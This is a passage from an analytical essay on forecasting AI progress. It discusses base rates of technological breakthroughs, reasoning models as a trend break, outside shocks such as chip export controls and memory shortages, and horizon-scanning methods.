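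| Yearly rate | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 39% | 71% |

A forecast that depends on ten independent trends, each with a rate of 0.001, has a combined rate of 0.01, so it belongs in the second row.

Sempere estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large, clear jump at some point, and that those technologies have about a 1% chance of one each year. Over ten years this gives 0.10 × (1 − exp(−0.1)), or just under 1%, almost the same as AI Impacts' rate. For AI, Sempere raised the two figures to 30% and 2%, which gives 5.4% over ten years, but described the adjustment as unprincipled.

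The agreement between the two studies is weaker than it looks, because the rate depends heavily on the denominator. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all its trends, including thousands of early years with poor data, the rate fell to about 0.0002. Counting by records instead of years raises the rate. Large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend. According to Epoch AI, 13 reasoning models, the kind that use inference-time scaling, set a new record for general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, or about seven and a half a year. If each new record had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance would be about 10% a year, a hundred times the figure from counting years. Frequent releases probably don't increase the number of breakthroughs that much, but a field that does a decade's worth of experiments in a year probably has them more often than once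 in a thousand years.

### Where breakthroughs come from

Base rates are averages, so they don't show a forecaster where breakthroughs are more likely. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They treated each paper as a combination of keywords, which describe its content, and of cited journals, which show the fields it draws on. Their model predicts the next year's combinations from how closely the keywords or journals were related in earlier work and how popular each one was. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

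They then counted "hits", the 10% of papers from each year with the most citations. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits. One paper that imported a method described a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. Its keywords were ordinary, but it combined computing with biology, which put it in the top 3% for surprising journals, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers ever.

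Papers by researchers who published for an audience far from their own field were up to 3.5 times as likely to be hits. Writing for a distant audience predicted success better than having a mixed team or a varied career. If AI follows the same pattern, a forecaster who asks only AI researchers which breakthroughs are coming will miss some of the most likely sources.

This result warrants caution. Shi and Evans studied only published work, so their data omit outsiders whose ideas failed to convince a reviewer. They do not claim to have shown that distance causes success. Citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers, not whether it broke a trend in performance. Among patents, inventors from distant fields had no significant advantage. AI research resembles both science and engineering, so it is unclear whether the result for papers or the one for patents applies.

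*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most influential papers mostly combined earlier work in very conventional ways but also included a few unusual combinations. Papers of this type were twice as likely to be highly cited. Reasoning models fit this description fairly well, since they combine language models with reinforcement learning, a decades-old method of training by trial and reward.

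### What the famous misjudgements are worth

People who argue for expecting surprises often quote experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that people who talked of using atomic energy were talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech on 12 September and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same day. The first reactor worked in December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. In 1901, as he recalled in 1908, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

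Rutherford's remark was more careful than the legend suggests. He was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which nobody could do in 1933. A cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out that condition and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Other experts did not rule the idea out. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi answered 10%.

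Wright's prediction was simply wrong, but people still tell both stories because events made them embarrassing. Suppose experts predict 1,000 times that some invention is decades away and are right 980 times. The 20 failures would still fill a book of quotations, and a reader of that book could not tell whether experts fail in 2% of cases or in half. Such stories therefore can't be used to estimate how often experts miss a breakthrough. They show only that people very close to one can fail to see it coming, which is a good reason never to treat "decades away" as a probability of zero.

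Fame is also a poor guide because some famous breakthroughs did not clearly break a trend. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put progress against American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of trend, because treatment was already improving fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only an estimated 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, and the data are too poor to be sure of even that.

Famous inventions can also precede the trend break by years. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction came 12 years before the atomic bomb, and the Wright brothers' first flight came 16 years before the first nonstop transatlantic flight. Someone who revised their forecast after the Wright brothers flew in 1903 would have had plenty of time to prepare for the transatlantic record in 1919.

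### Deep learning, transformers and reasoning models

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the dominant method in AI after a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, and Grace puts its lead at only a few years. That trend was based on only two years of earlier contest results, so this is weak evidence about whether AlexNet broke it.

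Ten years is also an extreme threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 145,000-fold in ten years. If existing agents could complete one-hour tasks, a new model would have to complete tasks of more than 70 working years to count as a jump. An invention could cause a much smaller jump and still make every published forecast obsolete.

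The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. Epoch AI's analysis of its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, begins in December 2021, so it cannot show whether the transformer broke a trend.

The evidence is much better for reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record scores up to December 2025 and found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15, with the best-fitting break in April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date of the break ended in August 2024, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September, so this fit alone does not identify the cause.

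Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data sets and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. The data sets were the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

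WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for those conditions. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. AI Impacts' method can be applied to Epoch's two fitted lines. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was almost 5 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the gap between the new line and an extension of the old one had reached 18 points, or nearly three years of progress. Reasoning models therefore brought a small jump followed by a large change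 in slope. This counts as a trend break because the change has lasted and did not follow from the earlier trend, but it would not appear in a count of jumps equal to a century of progress.

Grace noticed that the growth rate had changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, even a modest jump is a reason to raise the expected growth rate as well as the current level.

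### The case that scaling absorbs inventions

Some forecasters would leave breakthroughs out of the calculation, arguing that the trend already includes them. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year because people kept inventing new methods. Thirty independent improvements of 3.7% each would produce a year's growth. Extending the trend and then adding a bonus for new ideas would therefore count ordinary ideas twice.

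Telecommunications is the best precedent for this view. AI Impacts measured how much information a link could carry and how far. Between 1840 and 2015, as engineers moved from the telegraph to optical fibre, it found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Language models are another example. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about ten times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) as the largest language model before it, yet its errors in predicting text fell roughly as a known scaling law implied. Many observers were instead surprised that a company had paid for such a large model.

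On this view, the acceleration of 2024 could also fade. Matheus Popst argues that companies may be expanding new training methods from a very low base. In a hypothetical example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing power used for training. A company can increase it a hundredfold while roughly doubling the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power, and progress slows again. Neither records up to June 2026 nor METR's November estimate for Anthropic shows such a slowdown, although help from AI could be hiding a fading gain from reinforcement learning.

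The argument from scaling works when new inventions are about as large and as frequent as past ones. A forecaster who used it before 2024 to dismiss reasoning models would have been off by nearly three years of progress within two years. The argument also doesn't account for thresholds, where a smooth trend has sudden effects.

A rate estimated from AI's own record is no more certain. Epoch AI's analysis covers four years and contains one break. Taken literally, that gives a rate of 0.25 a year and a 63% chance of another break within the next four years. But with only one event, the 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.006 to 1.4 a year, and the range for the probability from 2.5% to more than 99%. A rate of 0.05 a year is well inside that range and would give an 18% chance, but a forecaster who chooses it is relying on judgement. The rate also doesn't show whether a break would be upward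 or downward. AI Impacts counted only leaps forward, and some of them were followed by long periods without progress. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

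## Tracing how shocks from outside reach AI development

Some trend breaks begin with a cross-domain shock, an event in one field, such as war, trade or law, that changes the course of another. Most AI forecasters know that a war could disrupt the supply of chips, but they can't tell from this alone which number in the forecast to change, or by how much.

### From the event to the forecast

A forecaster can trace step by step how a shock from outside AI affects its development. The shock reaches AI through a channel, which may be inputs (such as chips and electricity), money, rules, public attitudes or talent. The size of the effect depends on how heavily AI development relies on that channel. People then respond, for example by finding a substitute, and the change either fades or lasts.

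In an invented example, an earthquake halves deliveries of new AI chips for a year. A company that had planned to double its computing power from 100 units to 200 reaches only 150, 25% less than planned. If ζ, the exponent on computing power in Kwa's model, is 0.5, the company's software research runs at √0.75, or 87%, of the planned speed by the end of the year. Halving deliveries slows research by only 13% because the company still has its old chips and its researchers.

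The company can reduce the loss by moving chips from customers to research, though this costs it revenue. It returns to its planned path if the factories later make up the missed deliveries, but stays behind if they only return to their old rate of production.

The other channels are harder to quantify. Public attitudes, for example, slow research mostly by changing what politicians will vote for and what investors will fund, so the forecaster has to trace another step before reaching a quantity in the model.

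### Why similar pressure has different results

How people respond to a shock depends on what alternatives exist when it arrives. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) describes technological change at three levels. A regime is the established way of doing something, including its firms, equipment, rules and habits. A niche is a small, protected market in which people develop a new technology. The landscape is the outside world that people in the regime cannot influence in the short run, including slow cultural change, wars and oil prices.

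They suggest four signs that an alternative is ready to spread: its developers have settled on a dominant design, powerful backers have joined them, its price and performance have improved and people expect more improvement, and it has more than 5% of the market. The table shows how readiness changes the outcome.

| Outside pressure | Alternatives | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Not ready | Established organisations change direction | Dutch cities replaced cesspools with sewers |
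| Large, sudden and on several fronts | Not ready | The regime breaks up, and several technologies compete until one wins | American cities went from horses to cars |
| Strong | Ready to compete | The alternative replaces the main technology | British shipping went from sail to steam |
| Varied | Ready to fit into the existing system | Firms adopt new parts, which gradually change the whole | American factories moved to mass production |

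Without outside pressure, the regime usually continues and improves in small steps. If pressure builds slowly, a field may go through several of these changes, one after another.

The effect of an outside shock depends on when it arrives, as the history of the steamship shows. From 1838 the British government paid for steamships to carry mail, which gave builders a protected market while they improved their engines and hulls. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and sailing ships could not use it. Steamships replaced them between 1870 and 1890. If the canal had opened in 1830, before steamships could compete on ocean routes, it would have helped them much less.

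When no alternative is ready, it is hard to predict which one will win. Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars in 1900. Five years later they bought 18,699 petrol cars, while sales of the other two had fallen slightly. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that cars would replace horses and still have chosen the wrong engine.

Geels and Schot warn that their pathways are ideal types and that real cases mix them. Their own example of the shift from horses to cars is mixed, because electric trams took over the street railways before cars displaced the trams. They also chose their examples with hindsight. Their scheme is therefore better for identifying what a forecaster should check than for predicting which path a field will take. In AI, a forecaster could check which alternatives to large transformers trained on graphics chips would be ready if chips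 or money ran short, or if permission became harder to get.

### When shocks combine

Shocks in different fields can also have a common cause or set each other off. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe three processes behind such crises. In the first, a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until it exceeds what a system can absorb, then the system changes suddenly. In the second, several stresses act on one system at once. In the third, a "ramifying cascade", a failure spreads through a tightly connected network.

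Homer-Dixon and colleagues illustrate the framework with the 2008 financial crisis. Easy credit had left banks with risky mortgage debt, while rising demand and ageing oil fields had left little spare capacity in the oil market. Oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in the first half of the year. They propose that expensive petrol pushed more people into default in the new American suburbs, where many had weak finances and long commutes. Banks lost confidence in each other, trade collapsed, and oil fell below $50. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis, so the petrol link is a hypothesis. The fall in oil prices after trade collapsed is easier to establish.

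A forecaster needs to know whether a result requires all of the stresses or only one. An embargo or a factory fire alone can cause a chip shortage, but a joint slowdown by the United States and China requires both governments to agree. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the first relationship additive and the second multiplicative, and they note that real crises may combine the two.

Dependence between shocks can greatly change the chance that they happen together. If an embargo and a financial crisis each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If half of all embargoes would cause a financial crisis, the chance of both is 5%. Studying each shock separately can also understate their combined effect. A company that can absorb a 20% loss of its planned chips will cope if either an embargo or a financial crisis removes 15%. If both happen and the losses add up to 30%, it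 will be short by 10% of its planned chips.

### Nuclear power after two accidents

American nuclear power is a useful test because many people attribute its decline to a single shock. According to Poberejsky and Gex (2024), the United States once aimed to have 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. They argue that the fleet stopped growing because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979.

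The accident clearly affected plants that were still under construction. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that their median overnight cost, which excludes interest, was 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that the amount of steel and concrete installed per hour of work dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. New rules required more documentation and testing, and inspectors now worked on site. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that longer construction also meant more interest.

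But costs had been rising for more than a decade. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a March 1968 government report that put the increase over the previous year at 15–20%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that construction costs rose by 190% across 48 reactors begun after 1966 and finished before the accident.

If the earlier 190% rise took place over six years of construction starts, costs grew by about 19% a year. If the plants unfinished at the time of the accident had been started four years later, on average, than those finished before it, this trend alone would have doubled their cost, leaving a factor of 1.4 for the accident and everything else after 1979. With a gap of only two years, the trend would explain a factor of 1.4 and leave about 2. The six years and both gaps are assumptions, but in either case the figure of 2.8 overstates the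 accident's effect.

The accident explains even less of the collapse in orders. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, adds that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

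Another shock had already reached the industry through demand. Utilities had planned for electricity use to grow by 7% a year, but after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 it grew by about 3%. Over ten years, that gap leaves demand about a third below the plan. Utilities normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates of around 20% also made it very expensive to finance a plant that took a decade to build.

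Some of the earlier rise in costs was related to safety. Pielke reports that the number of regulatory guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that the changes sometimes required builders to tear out finished work. Rules were therefore already affecting construction before the accident, and their effect grew afterward. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, but these had many causes. They attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference from safety work.

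Comparing countries gives another check. Koomey notes that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident. But Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes data on 349 reactors in seven countries, in which costs rose unusually steeply in the United States and fell in South Korea. Koomey and colleagues reply that the Korean figures come from the country's own utility and that nobody has audited them. The comparison suggests that costs can rise without an accident, but the accident could still have had a large effect in the United States.

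The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 affected nuclear power more through public attitudes. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates that democracies afterwards added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors per country each year, while the decline in other countries was at most 0.3. It also finds that donations from fossil fuel companies to members of the US Congress became associated with votes against nuclear power only after the disaster. Public fear may have given fossil fuel companies, which already opposed nuclear power, a better chance of winning those votes.

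But Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, which reflect orders placed many years earlier. An American reactor ordered in 1973 that took 12 years to build would have opened in 1985. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so American growth was going to stop at about the time of Chernobyl anyway. The IIIEE, a research institute at Lund University, offers another explanation for the worldwide slowdown: by the 1990s, no large, rich countries with fast-growing demand were left to adopt nuclear power.

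The evidence suggests that Three Mile Island made unfinished plants considerably slower and more expensive to build, but that weak demand and rising costs had already ended new orders. The decline also lasted because alternatives were available. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, and the electricity generated outside the utilities grew from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. A forecaster who watched only the number of working reactors would have seen steady growth until the mid-1980s, a decade after new orders stopped. AI has similar but shorter delays, because companies train today's models in data centres they planned years ago.

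### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

The growth of video games was probably the outside event that helped AI most. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main algorithms for training deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Companies designed graphics chips to do the many simple calculations needed at once to draw a scene in a game, and training a neural network requires much the same arithmetic.

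Hooker compares two experiments to show the size of the change. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The shock reached AI development through its inputs, in this case chips, on which deep learning depended almost completely. The change lasted because researchers chose methods that ran well on the new chips, which gave manufacturers a reason to design later chips for those methods. The case also fits Geels and Schot's account of readiness, because gamers had paid for years of improvement before most AI researchers needed the chips.

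In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match human intelligence in the 2020s. He extended the long decline in the price of computation. Such a trend can include the benefit of graphics chips even if the forecaster never considers them, but it could not have shown which AI methods would benefit from them. Leaving out video games therefore did little harm to a forecast of computing power, but it could have ruined a forecast of which research programme would succeed.

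### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This was a grey swan, because anyone forecasting Chinese AI could have given such restrictions a probability. Nineteen months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

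The controls changed the rules on chip sales, which then limited an input to AI development. Their effect depended on whose progress one was forecasting, because they stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but not American ones. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing slower versions for China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The US government restricted those versions in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

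That opening did not last. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, carried reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China and had now also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt followed tighter American rules against Chinese use of data centres abroad. The digest also linked to a report that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up in at least two data centres in China. AI 2027 had assumed in April 2025 that smuggling would help China keep about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

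A forecaster who modeled the 2022 export controls as a single, permanent cut in China's chip supply would have missed the evasion and the policy reversals. The long-term effect depends on whether Chinese chips become a full substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's AI chips already have powerful backers and large customers, two of the signs that an alternative is ready. If their performance catches up, the controls will have helped to replace Nvidia in China, and lifting them later may not restore Nvidia's position there.

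### The memory shortage of 2026

AI chips, phones and computers all need large amounts of fast memory. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory capacity. IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

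This shock began inside AI, when AI companies ordered more memory than manufacturers could supply. The shortage spread to other industries and raised the price of AI's own inputs. It does not fit neatly into Geels and Schot's "landscape", the forces that people in a field cannot influence in the short run. AI companies are now large enough to change conditions that forecasters treat as external.

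The immediate effect on AI is smaller than the effect on phones, because AI companies have signed long contracts and can pay more than makers of cheap phones can. IDC expected sales of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Memory manufacturers can build more factories, but these take years to finish, and IDC expected phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027.

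People had foreseen the memory bottleneck but not its size. Epoch AI named memory as one of the limits on chip production in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), but concluded that much larger training runs would still be possible by 2030. In December 2025, IDC published scenarios for the coming shortage in which phone and PC shipments fell by less than 10% in 2026, even in the worst case. IDC correctly predicted the cause and direction, but the outcome fell outside its range.

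### The political turn of autumn 2026

The political response to AI also began inside the field. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

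If a company uses each new model to start work on the next, and a cycle normally takes six months, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months, or by 41%. The effective delay would be smaller if researchers used the wait for other productive work.

The governments' responses were mixed. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, but told reporters in early November that he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary described an agreement on military decisions, but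 Voice of America noted that it appeared in no written statement.

Company leaders had therefore changed their public position, but neither government had accepted a binding limit on training. The effect on computing power or research speed was still close to zero in early December, and its duration was unknown. A forecaster can reasonably treat a speech as evidence that a slowdown has become more likely, but not as a slowdown itself.

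AI 2027 included an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down in late 2027, but did not give it a probability. The AI Futures Project's latest numerical forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so the political turn could not change the forecast dates.

### Whether politics is harder to forecast than technology

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that this is a general weakness. "Alpha" is an investor's term for an advantage over the market. Some AI forecasters gained an advantage by extending technical trends to conclusions that other people found too strange to believe. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on, and extending a trend line can't predict how voters will respond to an AI accident.

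The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The table gives Nardo's verdicts on its claims and adds a category for what each claim depended on.

| Claim | Verdict | Mainly depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then reason in written notes, then act as agents | Right | Technology |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5×10²⁵ operations | Right | Technology and spending |
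| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right | Technology and adoption |
| By 2023, revenue can pay for training runs of over $100 million | Right | The economy |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right | Culture and company policy |
| AI propaganda surges | Mostly wrong | Politics |
| The internet splits into separate ideological systems | Wrong | Culture |
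| Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong as predicted | Culture and company policy |
| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Probably wrong | Politics and technology |

The strength of the pattern depends on which claims count as technical. If all five correct claims do and the other four do not, chance alone would produce that split once in 126 times. But the claims about revenue and chatbots' feelings are hard to call technical. If those two are counted as non-technical, all three technical claims are correct, and so are two of the six others. With five correct claims out of nine, all three technical claims would be correct by chance about 12% of the time. Nine claims by one author, picked by someone making an argument, cannot establish whether technical claims are more likely to be correct.

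The verdict on Kokotajlo's persuasion claim is also too simple, because he was right that AI would become persuasive but apparently wrong about how much it would change politics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved them by only one. Kokotajlo's apparent error was about how people would use the technology, which supports Nardo's distinction.

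The technical record is less impressive once other forecasters are included. Todd's comparison showed that even AI experts underestimated recent progress, and Cotra admitted to doing so more than once. Nardo's claim fits a small group who took trends seriously, but not AI forecasters generally.

Nardo adds that forecasts are becoming less precise, because the 2021 scenario described a single future while AI 2027 gave broad distributions and more than one branch. But a single story can hide as much uncertainty as a wide distribution shows, so the change may be an improvement in method. Nardo's stronger point is that AI 2027 expected China to centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The sensible response is to include explicit branches for politics instead of holding it fixed, with wide ranges where the record is poor.

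### Writing a shock into a forecast

A branch needs an event that people can recognise, a probability, an effect on a driver and a duration. "Trouble over Taiwan" is too vague an event. A usable version would be "deliveries of leading AI chips to American companies fall by at least half for three months in a row before the end of 2027". Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia would not by itself move the forecast into this branch.

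The easiest way to include the effect is to measure progress in normal months. In this invented example, the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone needs at most 18 months of normal progress, a 50% chance that it needs at most 30, and an 80% chance that it needs at most 48. Probabilities change linearly between these points.

A chip disruption begins in month 6, lasts 18 months and slows progress to 60% of its normal speed. By month 30, the field has made 6 + (18 × 0.6) + 6, or 22.8, months' worth of normal progress. The chance that this is enough is 20% + 30% × (4.8 / 12), or 32%. In another branch, a political slowdown also begins in month 6 and has the same effect on speed, but it doesn't end, so the field makes only 20.4 months' worth of normal progress by month 30.

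| Branch | Probability | Milestone by month 30 | Milestone by month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major shock | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Temporary chip disruption | 15% | 32% | 68% |
| Lasting political slowdown | 10% | 26% | 52% |
| All branches together | 100% | 45% | 75% |

The last row is the weighted average of the others. The two shocks lower the chance of an early arrival by only about five points, because neither is likely. Raising the chance of the political slowdown to 30%, and lowering the chance of the first branch by the same amount, reduces the totals to 40% and 70%. Research into whether a shock would be temporary or lasting would help more with the forecast for month 48, where the difference is 16 points, than with the one for month 30, where it is small.

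These branches are mutually exclusive, so if a war over Taiwan could cause both a chip disruption and a political slowdown, the combination needs its own branch, with a probability that reflects their shared cause. The forecaster must also check that the original distribution does not already account for such events, to avoid counting them twice.

Some branches should include shocks that speed up progress, as video games did. If a military crisis led a government to fund AI so heavily that progress ran at 130% of its normal speed from month 6, the field would make 37.2 months' worth of normal progress by month 30. The chance of reaching the milestone by then would be 62%.

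## Searching for causes missing from the list

A forecaster can write a branch for a chip embargo because people have already thought of embargoes. To find causes missing from the list, forecasters can borrow search procedures from conservation, medicine, defence and project management. Most of these procedures collect what somebody already knows or combine known things in new ways, so they are better at finding grey swans and neglected drivers than at finding events nobody has imagined.

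### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, and conservation has one of the best-documented examples. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, although they could have foreseen it if they had been looking. The signs included the development of the technology decades earlier, the first commercial crops and the political campaign for biofuels.

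*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010) describes the first global scan that the ecologist William Sutherland and 22 others ran, in 2009. Each participant submitted one to four issues, for a total of 61. Everyone then recorded whether they had heard of each issue and scored it from 1 to 10, with high scores for issues that were poorly known but potentially important. The top 35 went forward, and participants brought back six more. At a meeting, two people gave an independent critique of each issue, everyone scored the issues again, and the group published 15.

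Later scans kept submissions and scores anonymous. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland explain in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* that organisers usually ask people to investigate issues outside their expertise, because people have fewer preconceptions about such issues. The method is cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000 in 2019.

An AI forecaster could ask 20 people for three developments each that published forecasts don't mention and that could change computing power, algorithms, money or rules. The group would drop whatever most members had already heard of, have two non-specialists check the evidence for each remaining item, then discuss the items and score them again. For each item it keeps, the group should state which of the four it would change. Sutherland and Ockendon found that specific issues, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic, worked better than vague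 ones, so "a shortage of large electrical transformers delays new data centres by two years" would be a better entry than "energy problems".

Scans tend to miss whatever lies outside the participants' reading and contacts. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people who understood new technologies well. Wintle and colleagues add that participants drift towards issues that are important but already well known. Software can search far more text than people can, but it needs keywords, and people can't choose those without some idea of what they are looking for. It also can't find what companies keep private, which is a serious limit in AI.

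Strict standards of evidence can also lead forecasters to leave out causes. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* criticises the British government's scanning for relying so heavily on robust evidence that it struggles to identify unknown unknowns. Ordinary forecasts will probably include a new cause by the time the evidence for it is robust.

### How well the scans have done

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics a decade after the first scan. Five had grown greatly in importance, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment. Six had developed moderately, one had shown little effect and three had not emerged.

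The successes were not obvious at the time. Wintle and colleagues report that in a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of the microplastics issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. But eight of the review's nine authors had taken part in the original scan. The review also had no comparison group, so fifteen topics chosen by one well-read person might have done as well.

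The review also doesn't show what share of the decade's major issues the scan caught, because it only checked how many of the 15 flagged topics became important. The share caught is the more important number for estimating how incomplete a list is. The scan caught a quarter of the major issues if 20 emerged over the decade, but only 5% if 100 did. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that research on missed issues is still needed.

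A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the 2016 scan included the possibility of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements then partly prevented. A forecaster who scores old warnings about AI will have the same problem if governments or companies respond to some of them.

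*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared a British early warning system's predictions about new health technologies with expert opinion of their impact three to five years later. The system had flagged 71% of the technologies that experts later judged important, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged were judged important. These figures imply that about 6 in every 100 technologies were important, and that the system would flag about 4 of those 6, along with 25 of the other 94.

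That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one takes an afternoon to check. The 71% is less reassuring, because its 95% interval runs from 36% to 92%. It also appears to cover only technologies on which the system made a prediction. If so, a technology the system never noticed would not count as a miss.
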